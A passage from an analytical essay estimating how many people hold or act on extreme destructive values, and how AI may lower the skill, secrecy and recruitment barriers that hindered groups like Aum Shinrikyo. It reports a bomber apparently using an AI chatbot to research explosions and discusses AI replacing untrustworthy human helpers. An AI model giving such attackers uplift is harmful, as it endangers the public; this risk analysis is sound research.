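The chance that somebody commits a destructive act depends on *p*, the share of capable people who would do it. Published figures that seem relevant to *p* differ enormously. In one American survey, a third of people approved of political violence for some cause, but only a few people per million worldwide take up arms for a fanatical movement. Most of this difference arises because approving of an act, being willing to commit it and committing it are separate things, and some arises because many people answer surveys carelessly.

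### A survey about hell

The most direct attempt to find out how many people want something terrible appears in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

1. If there is no hell, we should create one, so that all evil people suffer extremely and without end.
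2. The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
3. I would create such a system if I could.

Participants also said how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, from "not at all" to "forever", and what share of all people deserve to feel it forever. Althaus and co-authors call a participant "consistent and concerning" if that person agreed with a statement, chose "forever", and put the share at 1 per cent (over 80 million people) or more.

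| Consistent and concerning answers | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These percentages describe only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants. Althaus and co-authors dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped people whose answers contradicted each other, such as those who said that 80 per cent of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60 per cent deserves endless pain. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of participants remained after these exclusions. Looser and stricter exclusions gave similar results, though answers were slightly less punitive under the strictest, which left 748 people.

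The combined measure lowers the figures much more. In the American and British samples, 18–20 per cent agreed that we should create hell, compared with 51–57 per cent in the other four countries. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed, 25 per cent agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions.

Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, so a person who clicks at random agrees with any statement 43 per cent of the time, which isn't far below the figures from the four non-Western countries. The combined measure also requires choosing "forever" from eleven durations, so the same person would meet it only about 4 per cent of the time. Random clicking therefore cannot explain most of the 11–25 per cent. Someone who always picks the most extreme answer could still meet the measure, although the check for contradictions should catch many such people.

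The differences between countries are less reliable than the overall level. After the exclusions, each country had about 180 participants on average, which gives a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Althaus and co-authors also recruited their main American and British samples through one company, Prolific, and the other four countries through another, Positly. The two companies' participants differ even within one country, since 39 per cent of Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent on Positly.

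Agreement with creating hell correlated with sadism (rank correlation 0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). The strongest correlation was with wanting society to uphold one's own core principles whether or not other people agree. Another sign was believing that some texts, people or traditions are always correct. These correlations are modest, and people who tend to agree with whatever they read would inflate them.

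It is also unclear what the careful participants meant. Althaus and co-authors suspect that hurried readers took the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answered "very boo!" Others may have liked the idea of hell as a deterrent and never pictured anybody in it. The survey gives good reason to think that more than a few people will endorse limitless cruelty towards those they consider evil, but it doesn't measure how many would go through with it.

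### Counting the world's fanatics

The same work estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12 per cent of humanity, hold fanatical values. Althaus and co-authors built this number from older surveys, treating support for ideological violence as the best available sign of fanaticism, and added up four groups:

| Group | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | Surveys in the US and 19 African countries |
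| Radical Islamists | About 400 million | Surveys in 39 countries |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little |
| Radical communists | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of Chinese Communist Party members are true believers |

The rows add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion people, before a reduction for those who belong to more than one group.

About four-fifths of the gap between the low and high totals comes from the ethno-nationalists, for whom there is almost no usable data. For instance, about 40 million Americans agree that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country, but many may have been thinking of a foreign invasion.

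The figure for radical Islamists is less certain than it looks because it depends on which survey question one uses. Althaus and co-authors start from the roughly 350 million Muslims in the surveyed countries who support the death penalty for leaving Islam. Around 150 million say suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified. In Gallup polls from 2001 to 2007, 7 per cent of Muslims called the attacks of 11 September 2001 completely justified, and about 37 per cent called them at least partly justified. Applied to today's 2 billion Muslims, those percentages would give 140 million and 740 million.

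The Christian figure mixes different kinds of evidence. About 100 million are Africans who, judging by a 2008–2009 survey, think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity can be justified. Another 50 million or so are Americans who believe God has called Christians to exercise dominion over society, a belief that need not involve violence. The remaining 50 to 100 million come from a judgement about all other Christians.

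The most uncertain step may be inferring that people who support violence are fanatics. Althaus and co-authors reason that a person who approves of ideological violence must usually also have the other two features of fanatical values, certainty and hatred of an out-group. That seems hasty, since a villager may support the death penalty for apostasy because every authority he knows does, without having thought much about apostates. If only one in five of the people in the headcount had all three features, there would be 100 to 200 million fanatics.

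To check their estimate, Althaus and co-authors cite Gallup data from 2008–2010 implying that about 760 million adults thought it sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. This falls in the middle of their range, but it only weakly supports the estimate because the question didn't ask about ideology, certainty or hatred. They call their numbers rough approximations that could be too high or too low, because some people exaggerate their support for violence and others hide it.

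### How careless answers create extremists

Many online polls are "opt-in", meaning that people sign themselves up, often for small payments. Some respondents click through as fast as possible to collect the money. Their careless answers do little harm to estimates of common opinions but can ruin estimates of rare ones.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 American opt-in respondents about things that almost nobody has done. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 8 per cent said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were built, and 6 per cent said they used a social network he had made up. In all, 18 per cent gave at least one such answer. In an earlier opt-in survey described by The Nation, 12 per cent of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

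False answers like these produced an alarming headline in December 2023, when 20 per cent of respondents under 30 in an opt-in poll of Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center had found that young opt-in respondents were especially likely to answer "yes" to implausibly many questions, and it put the question to people it had recruited by mail. About 3 per cent of those under 30 agreed, UnHerd reported.

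The punishment survey could have the same problem, because both companies that supplied its participants use volunteers. According to Mercer, standard attention checks miss most bogus respondents. His own trap questions did better. Screening with them reduced the share of the sample who had answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions from 7 per cent to 1 per cent, but 7 per cent of those who remained gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers. However, he notes that inattentive people tend to choose options near the top of a list, and "forever" came last. Carelessness probably accounts for some of the 11–25 per cent but not all of it.

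Better technique will not let surveys find the rarest people. If one person in a million would destroy civilisation given the chance, a poll of ten thousand people would have about a 1% chance of including one. The same poll might include a thousand people who falsely claim to have been to space, so false reports of destructive intent could far outnumber real ones.

### Support for political violence

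Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in surveys about political violence in the United States. Earlier polls put support for it between 8 and 40 per cent. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, ran four survey experiments and concluded that careless answers and vague questions had inflated these figures. The median earlier estimate was 18.5 per cent and the team's was 2.9 per cent, according to *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*, which introduces an interview with Westwood.

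Surveys overstate support for violence partly because of how researchers score the answers. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that earlier surveys gave people no way to say "I don't know" and counted four of the five possible answers as accepting violence. A person who picks at random therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being counted as a supporter. If a fifth of respondents did this and 3 per cent of the rest really supported violence, the survey would report 18.4 per cent support, almost exactly the median of the earlier estimates. The one-fifth is only an assumption, but it shows how few careless respondents it would take to produce such an estimate.

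For *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 64,000 people over about a year, asking whether they supported particular crimes against political opponents. Of the 45,095 who passed an attention check, 3 per cent supported assault, 2.4 per cent arson, 1.9 per cent assault with a deadly weapon and 1.7 per cent murder. These shares barely changed during the year. When the same people answered again, their earlier answers strongly predicted their later ones, which would be unlikely if all the supporters were clicking at random.

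*Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with 35.6 per cent of Americans considering violence usually or always justified to advance at least one of twenty political aims. Bogus respondents are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the 8,248 participants belong to a panel that a polling firm recruits from postal addresses. But the survey defined violence as any physical force that could cause pain or injury, and the aims included stopping police violence, so the figure would include someone who thinks a bystander may shove an officer off a man he is choking.

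Listing twenty aims also gives each person twenty chances to be counted as supporting violence. In 2024, Wintemute and colleagues found that 26.2 per cent of respondents supported violence for at least one aim on a list of seventeen, and 32.3 per cent did on a list of twenty. If each answer had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly indicating support, a third of respondents would appear to support violence for at least one of twenty aims even if none of them did. Real mistakes are probably concentrated among a few people, so the true effect should be smaller.

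Far fewer people, between 2 and 3 per cent, said they were very or completely willing to commit violence themselves, either to support or to oppose the government's enforcement of its policies. Holliday and colleagues found similar levels of approval for specific crimes.

For IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), Ryan Kennedy used a newer method, with AI asking follow-up questions so that people explained their answers. He found that far fewer people endorsed political violence than in recent polls. IDEA is a democracy institute at Ohio State University. In one of the earlier polls, 24 per cent said that violence is justified in some instances, but most people who aren't pacifists could say that about some period of history.

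The corrected American figures are a few per cent, about a sixth of what earlier polls reported. Nobody has shown that the same correction applies to the global estimate of 500 million to 1 billion fanatics. If it did, that estimate would fall to roughly 80 to 170 million.

### Wanting to see it all burn

Some people may want destruction without belonging to any cause. The political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux call this a "Need for Chaos" and measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground" (quoted in *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*).

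The Need for Chaos scale mixes at least two motives, so not everyone who agrees with its items should be taken literally as a candidate for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation at any cost to themselves. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave a translation to 817 people and found that answers to the original seven items fell into two groups, which they named enjoyment of destruction and chaos-seeking for rebuilding. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Still, a person who wants to tear down institutions in order to build better ones needs other people to survive.

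Most fanatics want some people to survive, since they want their own side to win. Radical negative utilitarians, who might prefer an empty universe, are the group whose principles point most directly towards extinction. Althaus and co-authors think there are almost certainly fewer than 1,000 of them, and prominent members favour cooperation and compromise. Probably many more people would kill a city's inhabitants for a cause than would kill everyone.

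### From approving to acting

If 1.7 per cent of American adults support murdering political opponents, that is about 4.5 million people. If one in a thousand of them had committed such a murder in the past year, there would have been about twelve a day. The true number is far smaller, so nearly all of these people either don't mean what they say or never act on it.

Tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries travelled to Syria to join the Islamic State (ISIS). That is on the order of one for every ten thousand of the 400 million people whom Althaus and co-authors count as radical Islamists. The comparison is rough because many radicals despised ISIS, some fought nearer home, and the 400 million include people too old or ill to fight.

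Althaus and co-authors estimate that there are 5 to 50 million fanatical communists, and that 5,000 to 15,000 armed communist insurgents remain outside China. The gap between fanatics and insurgents is harder to interpret for communism because many of these fanatics belong to the party that already governs China and have no reason to start an insurgency.

People can also sincerely approve of something they expect others to do. Those who support the death penalty for apostasy mostly want courts and executioners to carry it out. They might never attack anyone because of this view, but it could matter a great deal if they gained control of a state.

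Fewer people act than approve partly because some lack the will, but also because acting is difficult, which matters more here. Travelling to Syria took money, contacts and a readiness to die, and many people who wanted to go may have lacked one of these. If acting becomes easier, some of those who only approved will start to act, and we cannot estimate how many from past counts.

### Which number the argument needs

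The evidence supports only order-of-magnitude estimates. The last column of the table below shows how many people must be able to commit an act for there to be a 50% chance that at least one of them would. These numbers come from the formula in the previous section and would hold if *p* equalled the share in that row.

| | Rough share of people | In a world of 8 billion | Number able to act for an even chance |
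|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing extreme violence or cruelty | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 80–800 million | 7–69 |
| Intending it, and accepting real costs, as ISIS volunteers did | About 1 in 100,000 | About 80,000 | About 69,000 |
| Attempting a massacre alone in a given year | Below 1 in a million | Fewer than 8,000 | More than 693,000 |

The middle row is the number of ISIS volunteers, in the tens of thousands, divided by the world's 2 billion Muslims, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The figure for attempts is an upper limit, because one attempt per million American adults would mean about 265 attempted ideological massacres in the country each year, many more than occur.

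The argument depends on *p*, the share of people who would attempt the act if it were easy, and none of these rows measures it exactly. Endorsement rates overstate *p* because most people who endorse such acts wouldn't attempt them, while past attempts understate it because practical difficulties stopped some people who would otherwise have tried. The right value lies somewhere between the two and depends on the act, since far fewer people are willing to end civilisation than to bomb a crowd. Bostrom's guess of more than one in a million for the worst case is consistent with all this evidence but not confirmed by it.

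Once enough people are able to commit an irreversible act alone, it makes little difference whether the world has a billion fanatics or fifty million.

The share of people who endorse extreme values matters when an outcome depends on counting or combining people's wishes, since a sixfold error in a survey could then change the result. Althaus and co-authors add that a powerful enough AI might ask people what they want and then do it, so that carrying out a wish would take no more effort than answering a survey. Even the thoughtless answers about hell would then affect the outcome.

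## What has held small extreme groups back, and is AI removing it?

The need for skill, money, time, secrecy and recruits has kept people from acting on extreme values, and these needs affect one another. Someone who lacks a skill can spend years learning it, or can hire or convert an expert, but the expert would then know the secret. A rich group can therefore still fail because it doesn't dare to ask anyone for help.

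### Why the need for helpers filters out extreme projects

When a leader has to recruit helpers one at a time, each person he approaches may join, decline and keep quiet, or go to the police. Quiet refusals only delay him, so his prospects depend on the ratio of people who would join to people who would inform. If a share *j* would join and a share *i* would inform, his chance of finding *k* helpers before anyone informs is (*j*/(*j* + *i*))^*k*.

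| Helpers needed | 99 joiners per informer | 9 joiners per informer | 1 joiner per informer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% | One in a billion |

The ratios are invented. The first might fit a protest that breaks a minor law, and the last probably overstates the help that someone planning a massacre could find. If both projects need ten helpers, the protest is about 900 times as likely as the massacre to find them. If both need one, it is only twice as likely, and if neither needs any, the difference disappears. A machine that did the work of nine of the ten helpers would raise the protesters' chance only from 90 to 99 per cent, but the killers' chance from 0.1 to 50 per cent.

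Recruits can still expose the group after they join. Suppose each recruit has a 2 per cent chance every year of leaving and talking. Three recruits would then keep a secret for five years about 74 per cent of the time, and thirty would do so about 5 per cent. A project that needs many people for a long time is therefore especially hard to hide.

Real leaders can avoid some of this. They approach people who already trust them, and they prevent refusals by hiding a job's criminal purpose from whoever does it. They can also recruit for a harmless cause and change the cause later.

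The need for helpers has mainly restrained extreme groups that had to hide, and it stops restraining a movement that controls a state. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists difficulty building broad coalitions as one of fanatics' disadvantages, but it also attributes 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and another 30 per cent to authoritarian ones. These regimes had enormous numbers of helpers. Althaus and co-authors think that fanatical movements attract many ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, along with opportunists and people who give in to group pressure. When the leader commands the police, people who object have nobody to report the movement to, and refusing to help becomes the dangerous choice.

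### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had to hide, but it had far more people and money than most such groups. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, draws on interviews with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. According to the study, the group wanted to kill far more people and spent about five years trying.

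Shoko Asahara, the founder of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, was a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in 1984 and at first preached against killing. He came to believe that a catastrophe was approaching and that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could prevent it. Recruits to this inner order had to give the group everything they owned and break off contact with their families. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 followers but only 390 monks and nuns. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the group's aim as moving from averting the apocalypse to surviving it, and finally to bringing it about.

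Before turning to mass murder, Asahara tried to win power by election. In 1990 the cult put up 25 candidates for the Japanese parliament and spent about 7 million dollars. All 25 lost, and Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes in his district. His followers' devotion helped him very little because each of them had only one vote. He also lost followers, as many monks and nuns who left the commune to campaign saw ordinary life again and quit. Asahara concluded that the public did not deserve saving, and Bleek thinks this defeat triggered his turn to mass murder.

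Neither money nor total membership seems to have limited the cult afterwards. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations it claimed 40,000 worldwide. It ran restaurants and electronics businesses and took over its members' property. The Mackenzie Institute reports that Japanese police estimated its assets peaked at more than a billion dollars, though estimates of a secretive group's wealth may be unreliable. Bleek says it was willing to spend millions on its weapons programmes.

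#### How the cult kept its helpers

People did try to leave. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a religious exercise, and the leaders secretly burned his body because a scandal could have led to the rejection of the cult's application for legal recognition as a religion. A friend of the dead man, who had seen what happened, decided to leave a few months later, and Asahara had him killed. In November 1989 senior members murdered a lawyer who represented families of the cult's recruits, along with his wife and one-year-old son. One of the killers later fled with 1.5 million dollars of the cult's money and demanded part of it in exchange for his silence.

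Asahara also made refusal difficult in less direct ways. One participant testified that Asahara always assigned a crime to several people, so that each watched the others and assumed somebody else would object if it was wrong. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, became nervous and depressed after helping to kill the lawyer's family. Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that this built his trust in Asahara.

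Danzig and colleagues found no sign that any of the leaders hesitated when they moved from killing individuals to attempting mass murder. Each crime had made it more dangerous to leave, because anyone who went to the police would have to confess his own part.

The model above assumes that everyone who joins knows what he is joining, but most of Aum's killers had joined a yoga and meditation group and accepted murder only after they had given up their homes, families and savings. Ordinary members knew even less. About a hundred people helped build and run the cult's chemical plant, and Bleek thinks the rank and file who worked on its weapons often did so unknowingly. The filter worked badly because Asahara could recruit people without telling them that he wanted to help bring about the end of the world.

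#### Why its results fell short

The need for secrecy nevertheless greatly harmed the cult's work by limiting whose skills it could use. A company can advertise for biologists, but Asahara had to choose from a small circle of trusted believers, about a dozen of whom personally carried out the crimes. He gave the work on bacteria to Seiichi Endo, a virologist whose knowledge of bacteria was mostly theoretical. The cult tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer with relevant experience. Fear of discovery also led its members to build poor versions of things they could have bought.

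Danzig and colleagues explain this in terms of supply and demand. Aum wanted weapons and would pay for them, but it lacked a supply of competent people it could trust. Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to face the same dilemma, because the fewer people know about a programme, the less likely the right expert is among them.

The cult also ignored some of the competence it had. Endo ranked high because of his religious standing and his success at fundraising, so his programme continued despite its failures. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, ranked low. When he protested in 1994 that the leaders had chosen an inferior method, his superior rebuked him and he had to use it anyway. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara. He demanded results on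 impossible schedules, which caused accidents.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks apparently harmed no one, and it was often unclear why they had failed. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others blamed what he had put into it. An ordinary laboratory would have asked an outside specialist, but the cult couldn't easily do that, and the people doing the work were poorly placed to judge it themselves. Asahara, the cult's leader, eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

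The police disrupted Aum's weapons programme more than they realised. Danzig and colleagues found their pursuit of the cult astonishingly weak, even after the lawyer's relatives found an Aum badge in his home. But when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the others assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities. Some months before the subway attack, the cult again feared a search and destroyed its purest sarin. It then carried out the attack in a hurry because another raid seemed close. Danzig and colleagues judged that a properly prepared attack would have killed many more people. However, they found no evidence that fear of punishment ever made the leaders give up their aims.

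Bleek stresses that Aum faced so many obstacles that removing any one of them would probably not have led to a successful biological attack. But he also thinks that the cult failed as much because it bungled as because the task was hard, and that another group might be less inept. Danzig and colleagues are struck by how often the cult failed, suffered accidents and started again. Nakagawa believed that it would have reached mass production within a few years. One eccentric group is too little evidence to judge how likely the next is to succeed, but Aum's history makes it unsafe to assume that repeated failure will discourage such people.

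### What an AI adviser would have changed

A capable AI could have helped the cult with the problem Danzig and colleagues consider most general. The leaders could have asked it questions they didn't dare ask an outside expert, without the risk that conscience or family would lead it to go to the police. It could also have given a second opinion on a failed experiment, regardless of Endo's rank. This assumes the AI would have answered, but developers train their models to refuse many such requests.

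Advice would have helped less with the cult's other weaknesses. One of Asahara's chemists told his superiors that they were making a mistake, and they overruled him. A leader who believes he is a saviour may dismiss an AI's warnings too. Endo would also still have lacked hands-on practice. Bleek emphasises *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by doing something repeatedly and find hard to put into words. A biologist may know from experience that a culture looks wrong without being able to explain why. An AI that has learned from written descriptions may lack some of this knowledge, and a novice may be unable to describe what he sees well enough for the AI to help.

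However, a group with an AI might not need to be as large as Aum. The cult's size created many of its problems, including the rivalries, the false reports and the members who wanted to leave. Two or three skilled people with good software would have little hierarchy to distort their decisions, but they would also lack Aum's buildings, wealth and obedient workers. Their advantage over a group like Aum would therefore be mainly in intellectual work.

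### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. He killed himself, injured other people and destroyed the clinic's building, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) reported in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* that the clinic's embryos were undamaged and that officials called the site possibly the largest bomb scene in Southern California's history.

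Investigators say that Bartkus was a pro-mortalist and an anti-natalist. The Justice Department summarises his view as holding that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. Anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, also has peaceful defenders, and it doesn't imply that bombing a clinic is acceptable. But Bartkus shows that at least one person was willing to die for values that are very far from the median and point towards a world without people. He attacked one building, which doesn't show whether he would have killed everyone if he could.

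Bartkus also had a helper, Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State whom he met in fringe online forums. Officials accused Park of shipping him about 180 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives and paying for another 90. Park stayed with Bartkus from 25 January to 8 February, and the two were "running experiments" in a garage, according to the FBI affidavit. NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) adds that Park had tried to recruit others through social media. The internet had already made it much easier for two people with very rare beliefs to find each other.

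The affidavit also says that, three days before Park's visit, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions with the precursor. A CNBC headline listed in the AI Incident Database went further, saying that the suspects used an AI chat program to help plan the attack. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* named Park as the person who consulted the chatbot, whereas the Justice Department named Bartkus. A trial might have established more, but Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reported that Park died weeks after prosecutors charged him.

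These documents don't show whether AI made the attack possible, made it easier, or made no difference. The Justice Department's summary leaves out what the program answered, whether Bartkus already knew it, and whether he used any of it in the bomb. Nearly four months passed between the query and the explosion, including two weeks of experiments with another person. Park sent the first shipments shortly before his visit, so the plan to use that chemical may well have preceded the question. Prosecutors dated his purchases from October 2022, more than two years earlier.

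Some obstacles were already low without AI. The FBI said that Bartkus had access to a large quantity of commercially available chemicals (Los Angeles Times, 2025), and he had only one known accomplice. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimate that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. AI can do little to make the quickest of these attacks easier. Any large effect it has on the danger to society would have to come from attacks that used to take longer and require more people.

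Replacing a human adviser with a company's AI removes the risk that the adviser will lose their nerve and confess, but it adds the risk that investigators will read the chat records, as they did in this case. A model running on the user's own computer would leave no such records with a company, so it matters how quickly freely available models catch up with the best ones.

### What a trial with novices measured

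A randomised trial can show what AI adds by giving it to some people at random and comparing their success with that of the rest. Researchers call the difference *uplift*. A criminal case cannot show uplift, because nobody can observe the same attacker without AI.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI models from the middle of 2025 helped 153 novices do laboratory work in biology. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core task (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In this trial, AI did not make novices competent at laboratory work.

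With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had fewer than a quarter of that. In an analysis chosen after the trial, they estimated that AI made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single task. Such estimates are less reliable than planned ones because researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and some will show an effect by chance.

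A 1.4-fold advantage could matter a great deal in a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, it would make success in the whole project about 5.4 times as likely. But real steps are not independent. People who fail at one probably lack the patience or dexterity for others too, and the results for the core task show no sign of a fivefold gain.

Unlike Aum's members, the trial's participants had no cause for which they would spend five years repeating failed experiments. But their task was easier than an attacker's, because they didn't have to hide, obtain suspicious materials or worry about the police. AI has also improved considerably since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a 2026 model. It is even weaker evidence about trained people, who might get much more from the same answers because they can tell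 which ones are wrong.

Uplift trials also don't measure how many people try. If AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed and persuades three times as many people to try, the expected number of successes rises by a factor of 4.2. An AI that made a difficult project look easy could increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. Most of the additional attempts would fail, and the police might catch some of the people responsible. But Aum's failed attacks harmed nobody and went largely unnoticed while its leaders tried again.

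### Cheap capability for building things

The clearest reductions in friction come from ordinary constructive work. Sumner (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the port of a 535,496-line codebase in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different programming language or system while keeping what it does. The work averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could write or even read carefully. A programmer who finished a hundred lines each working day would need more than twenty years to do the same.

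This is one account of one project, and porting suits AI unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so the AI can compare the two and correct its mistakes thousands of times without asking a person. Aum's leaders, by contrast, needed days or weeks to learn that something had failed, and then could not agree on why. AI probably removes the most friction from work that a computer can check quickly, which includes much of software and mathematics, and the least from physical work whose results come slowly or are ambiguous.

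AI has already made programming easier, so it should make cyberattacks easier before it does the same for biological attacks. Breaking into a computer system is largely software work that doesn't require a laboratory or a van, and an attacker often finds out at once whether an attempt has succeeded. However, defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses.

Most people have moderate values, so cheap capability will mostly serve ordinary aims, such as an engineer porting a program in eleven days, a small charity building a database or a scientist running a simulation. The majority's gains may outweigh the damage from a few hostile projects if others can repair that damage.

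The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling, which matters most to people with little money. If the price halved every six months, AI work that costs a million dollars today would cost about a thousand in five years. Aum could have paid the million, but a lone person on an ordinary salary could not. The lower price would make a project affordable for that person only if computer work were the main expense, because land, machinery and materials do not get cheaper nearly as fast.

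### Which frictions have fallen, and for whom

| Friction | How it affected Aum | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Few trusted members had the right training | Supplies much of the skill for software work; one small trial found no clear gain for laboratory novices |
| Money | Hardly a limit | Makes intellectual work cheaper, but not buildings or materials |
| Time | Years of trial and error | Shortens some software projects from years to days; experiments still take as long as they take |
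| Secrecy | Kept experts out and led to rushed decisions | Reduces the need to confide in people, but can leave records |
| Recruits | A dozen leaders and about a hundred plant workers | Replaces people who write, plan and program more readily than people who build and carry |

Novices have the most to gain from AI in principle, since they start with the least skill. They are also the group whose laboratory work with AI has been tested directly, and the test found no clear benefit. They probably do better in software, because they can often find out whether a program works by running it. But Sumner describes an engineer supervising the AI, and someone who doesn't know what a good result looks like can't supervise it well.

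Small groups that already have some skill seem likely to gain the most relative to their earlier power. Their members can recognise a wrong answer, but they have usually lacked enough trustworthy people. By the formula above, a group with a repellent aim becomes about 500 times as likely to complete its team if it needs one more helper instead of ten. Danzig and colleagues were particularly worried about groups with many trained biologists, such as a violent environmental movement might attract, because these groups could avoid the choice Aum faced between secrecy and competence. If AI can supply missing expertise, a group with only one or two biologists may come closer to that position. This is inferred from how such groups have failed, and no trial has tested it.

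States have the most money, equipment and staff to combine with AI, so their absolute gains are probably the largest. But they faced fewer obstacles than small groups to begin with. A government can recruit specialists openly and keep a large programme secret, which is why Danzig and colleagues thought state support would greatly increase the danger from a terrorist group. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, rulers and people planning a coup would also no longer depend on the obedience of those workers.

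In the LessWrong post *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, YonatanK (2025) offered money to anyone who would engage seriously with the danger that a small group might use AI that serves its wishes to kill most of humanity. He thought that people who study AI risk had neglected this danger because they worry mainly about AI that escapes human control. Mitchell Porter replied that war or genocide directed by politicians or generals seemed more likely than a clique wiping out everyone else, and that leaders with an overwhelming advantage would probably rather disarm their rivals than exterminate them.

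The record of past atrocities supports Porter on who has done the most killing. It is less useful for predicting what small groups would do with abilities they have never had. Aum's leaders wanted to kill on the scale of a state at war, and much of what stopped them was a shortage of competent people they could trust, the shortage AI is best suited to relieve.

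## Do the most determined and least constrained groups win?

Aum Shinrikyo's leaders were far more determined than the police who pursued them and accepted almost no limits on their methods, but they still failed. Unless one actor can decide the outcome alone, people with extreme values have to overcome others who resist them, so their success depends on each side's resources as well as its determination.

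### Determination and money

Economists often model such struggles as a *Tullock contest*, in which two sides spend effort to win a prize and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contestants who differ in strength, motivation or cunning. Determination counts as motivation here, because the more determined side values the prize more.

Suppose a majority values the prize at 10, a minority values it at 40, and a unit of effort costs either side 1. Call the majority's effort *x* and the minority's *y*. Each side adds effort until another unit would raise its expected winnings by no more than it costs. The two sides reach that point when

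- for the minority, 40*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1
- for the majority, 10*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

Both equations hold only if *y* = 4*x*. The minority therefore works four times as hard and wins 80 per cent of the time, which is also its share of the combined valuations (40 out of 50). Solving the equations gives an effort of 1.6 for the majority and 6.4 for the minority.

If the minority's budget *b* is less than 6.4, it spends all of it, the majority responds as well as it can, and the minority's chance of winning is √(*b*/10).

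| Minority's budget | Minority's effort | Majority's effort | Minority's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.16 | 32% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 6.4 or more | 6.4 | 1.6 | 80% |

The majority works hardest when the sides are evenly matched. As the minority's budget grows beyond 2.5, the majority does less because the prize isn't worth the effort.

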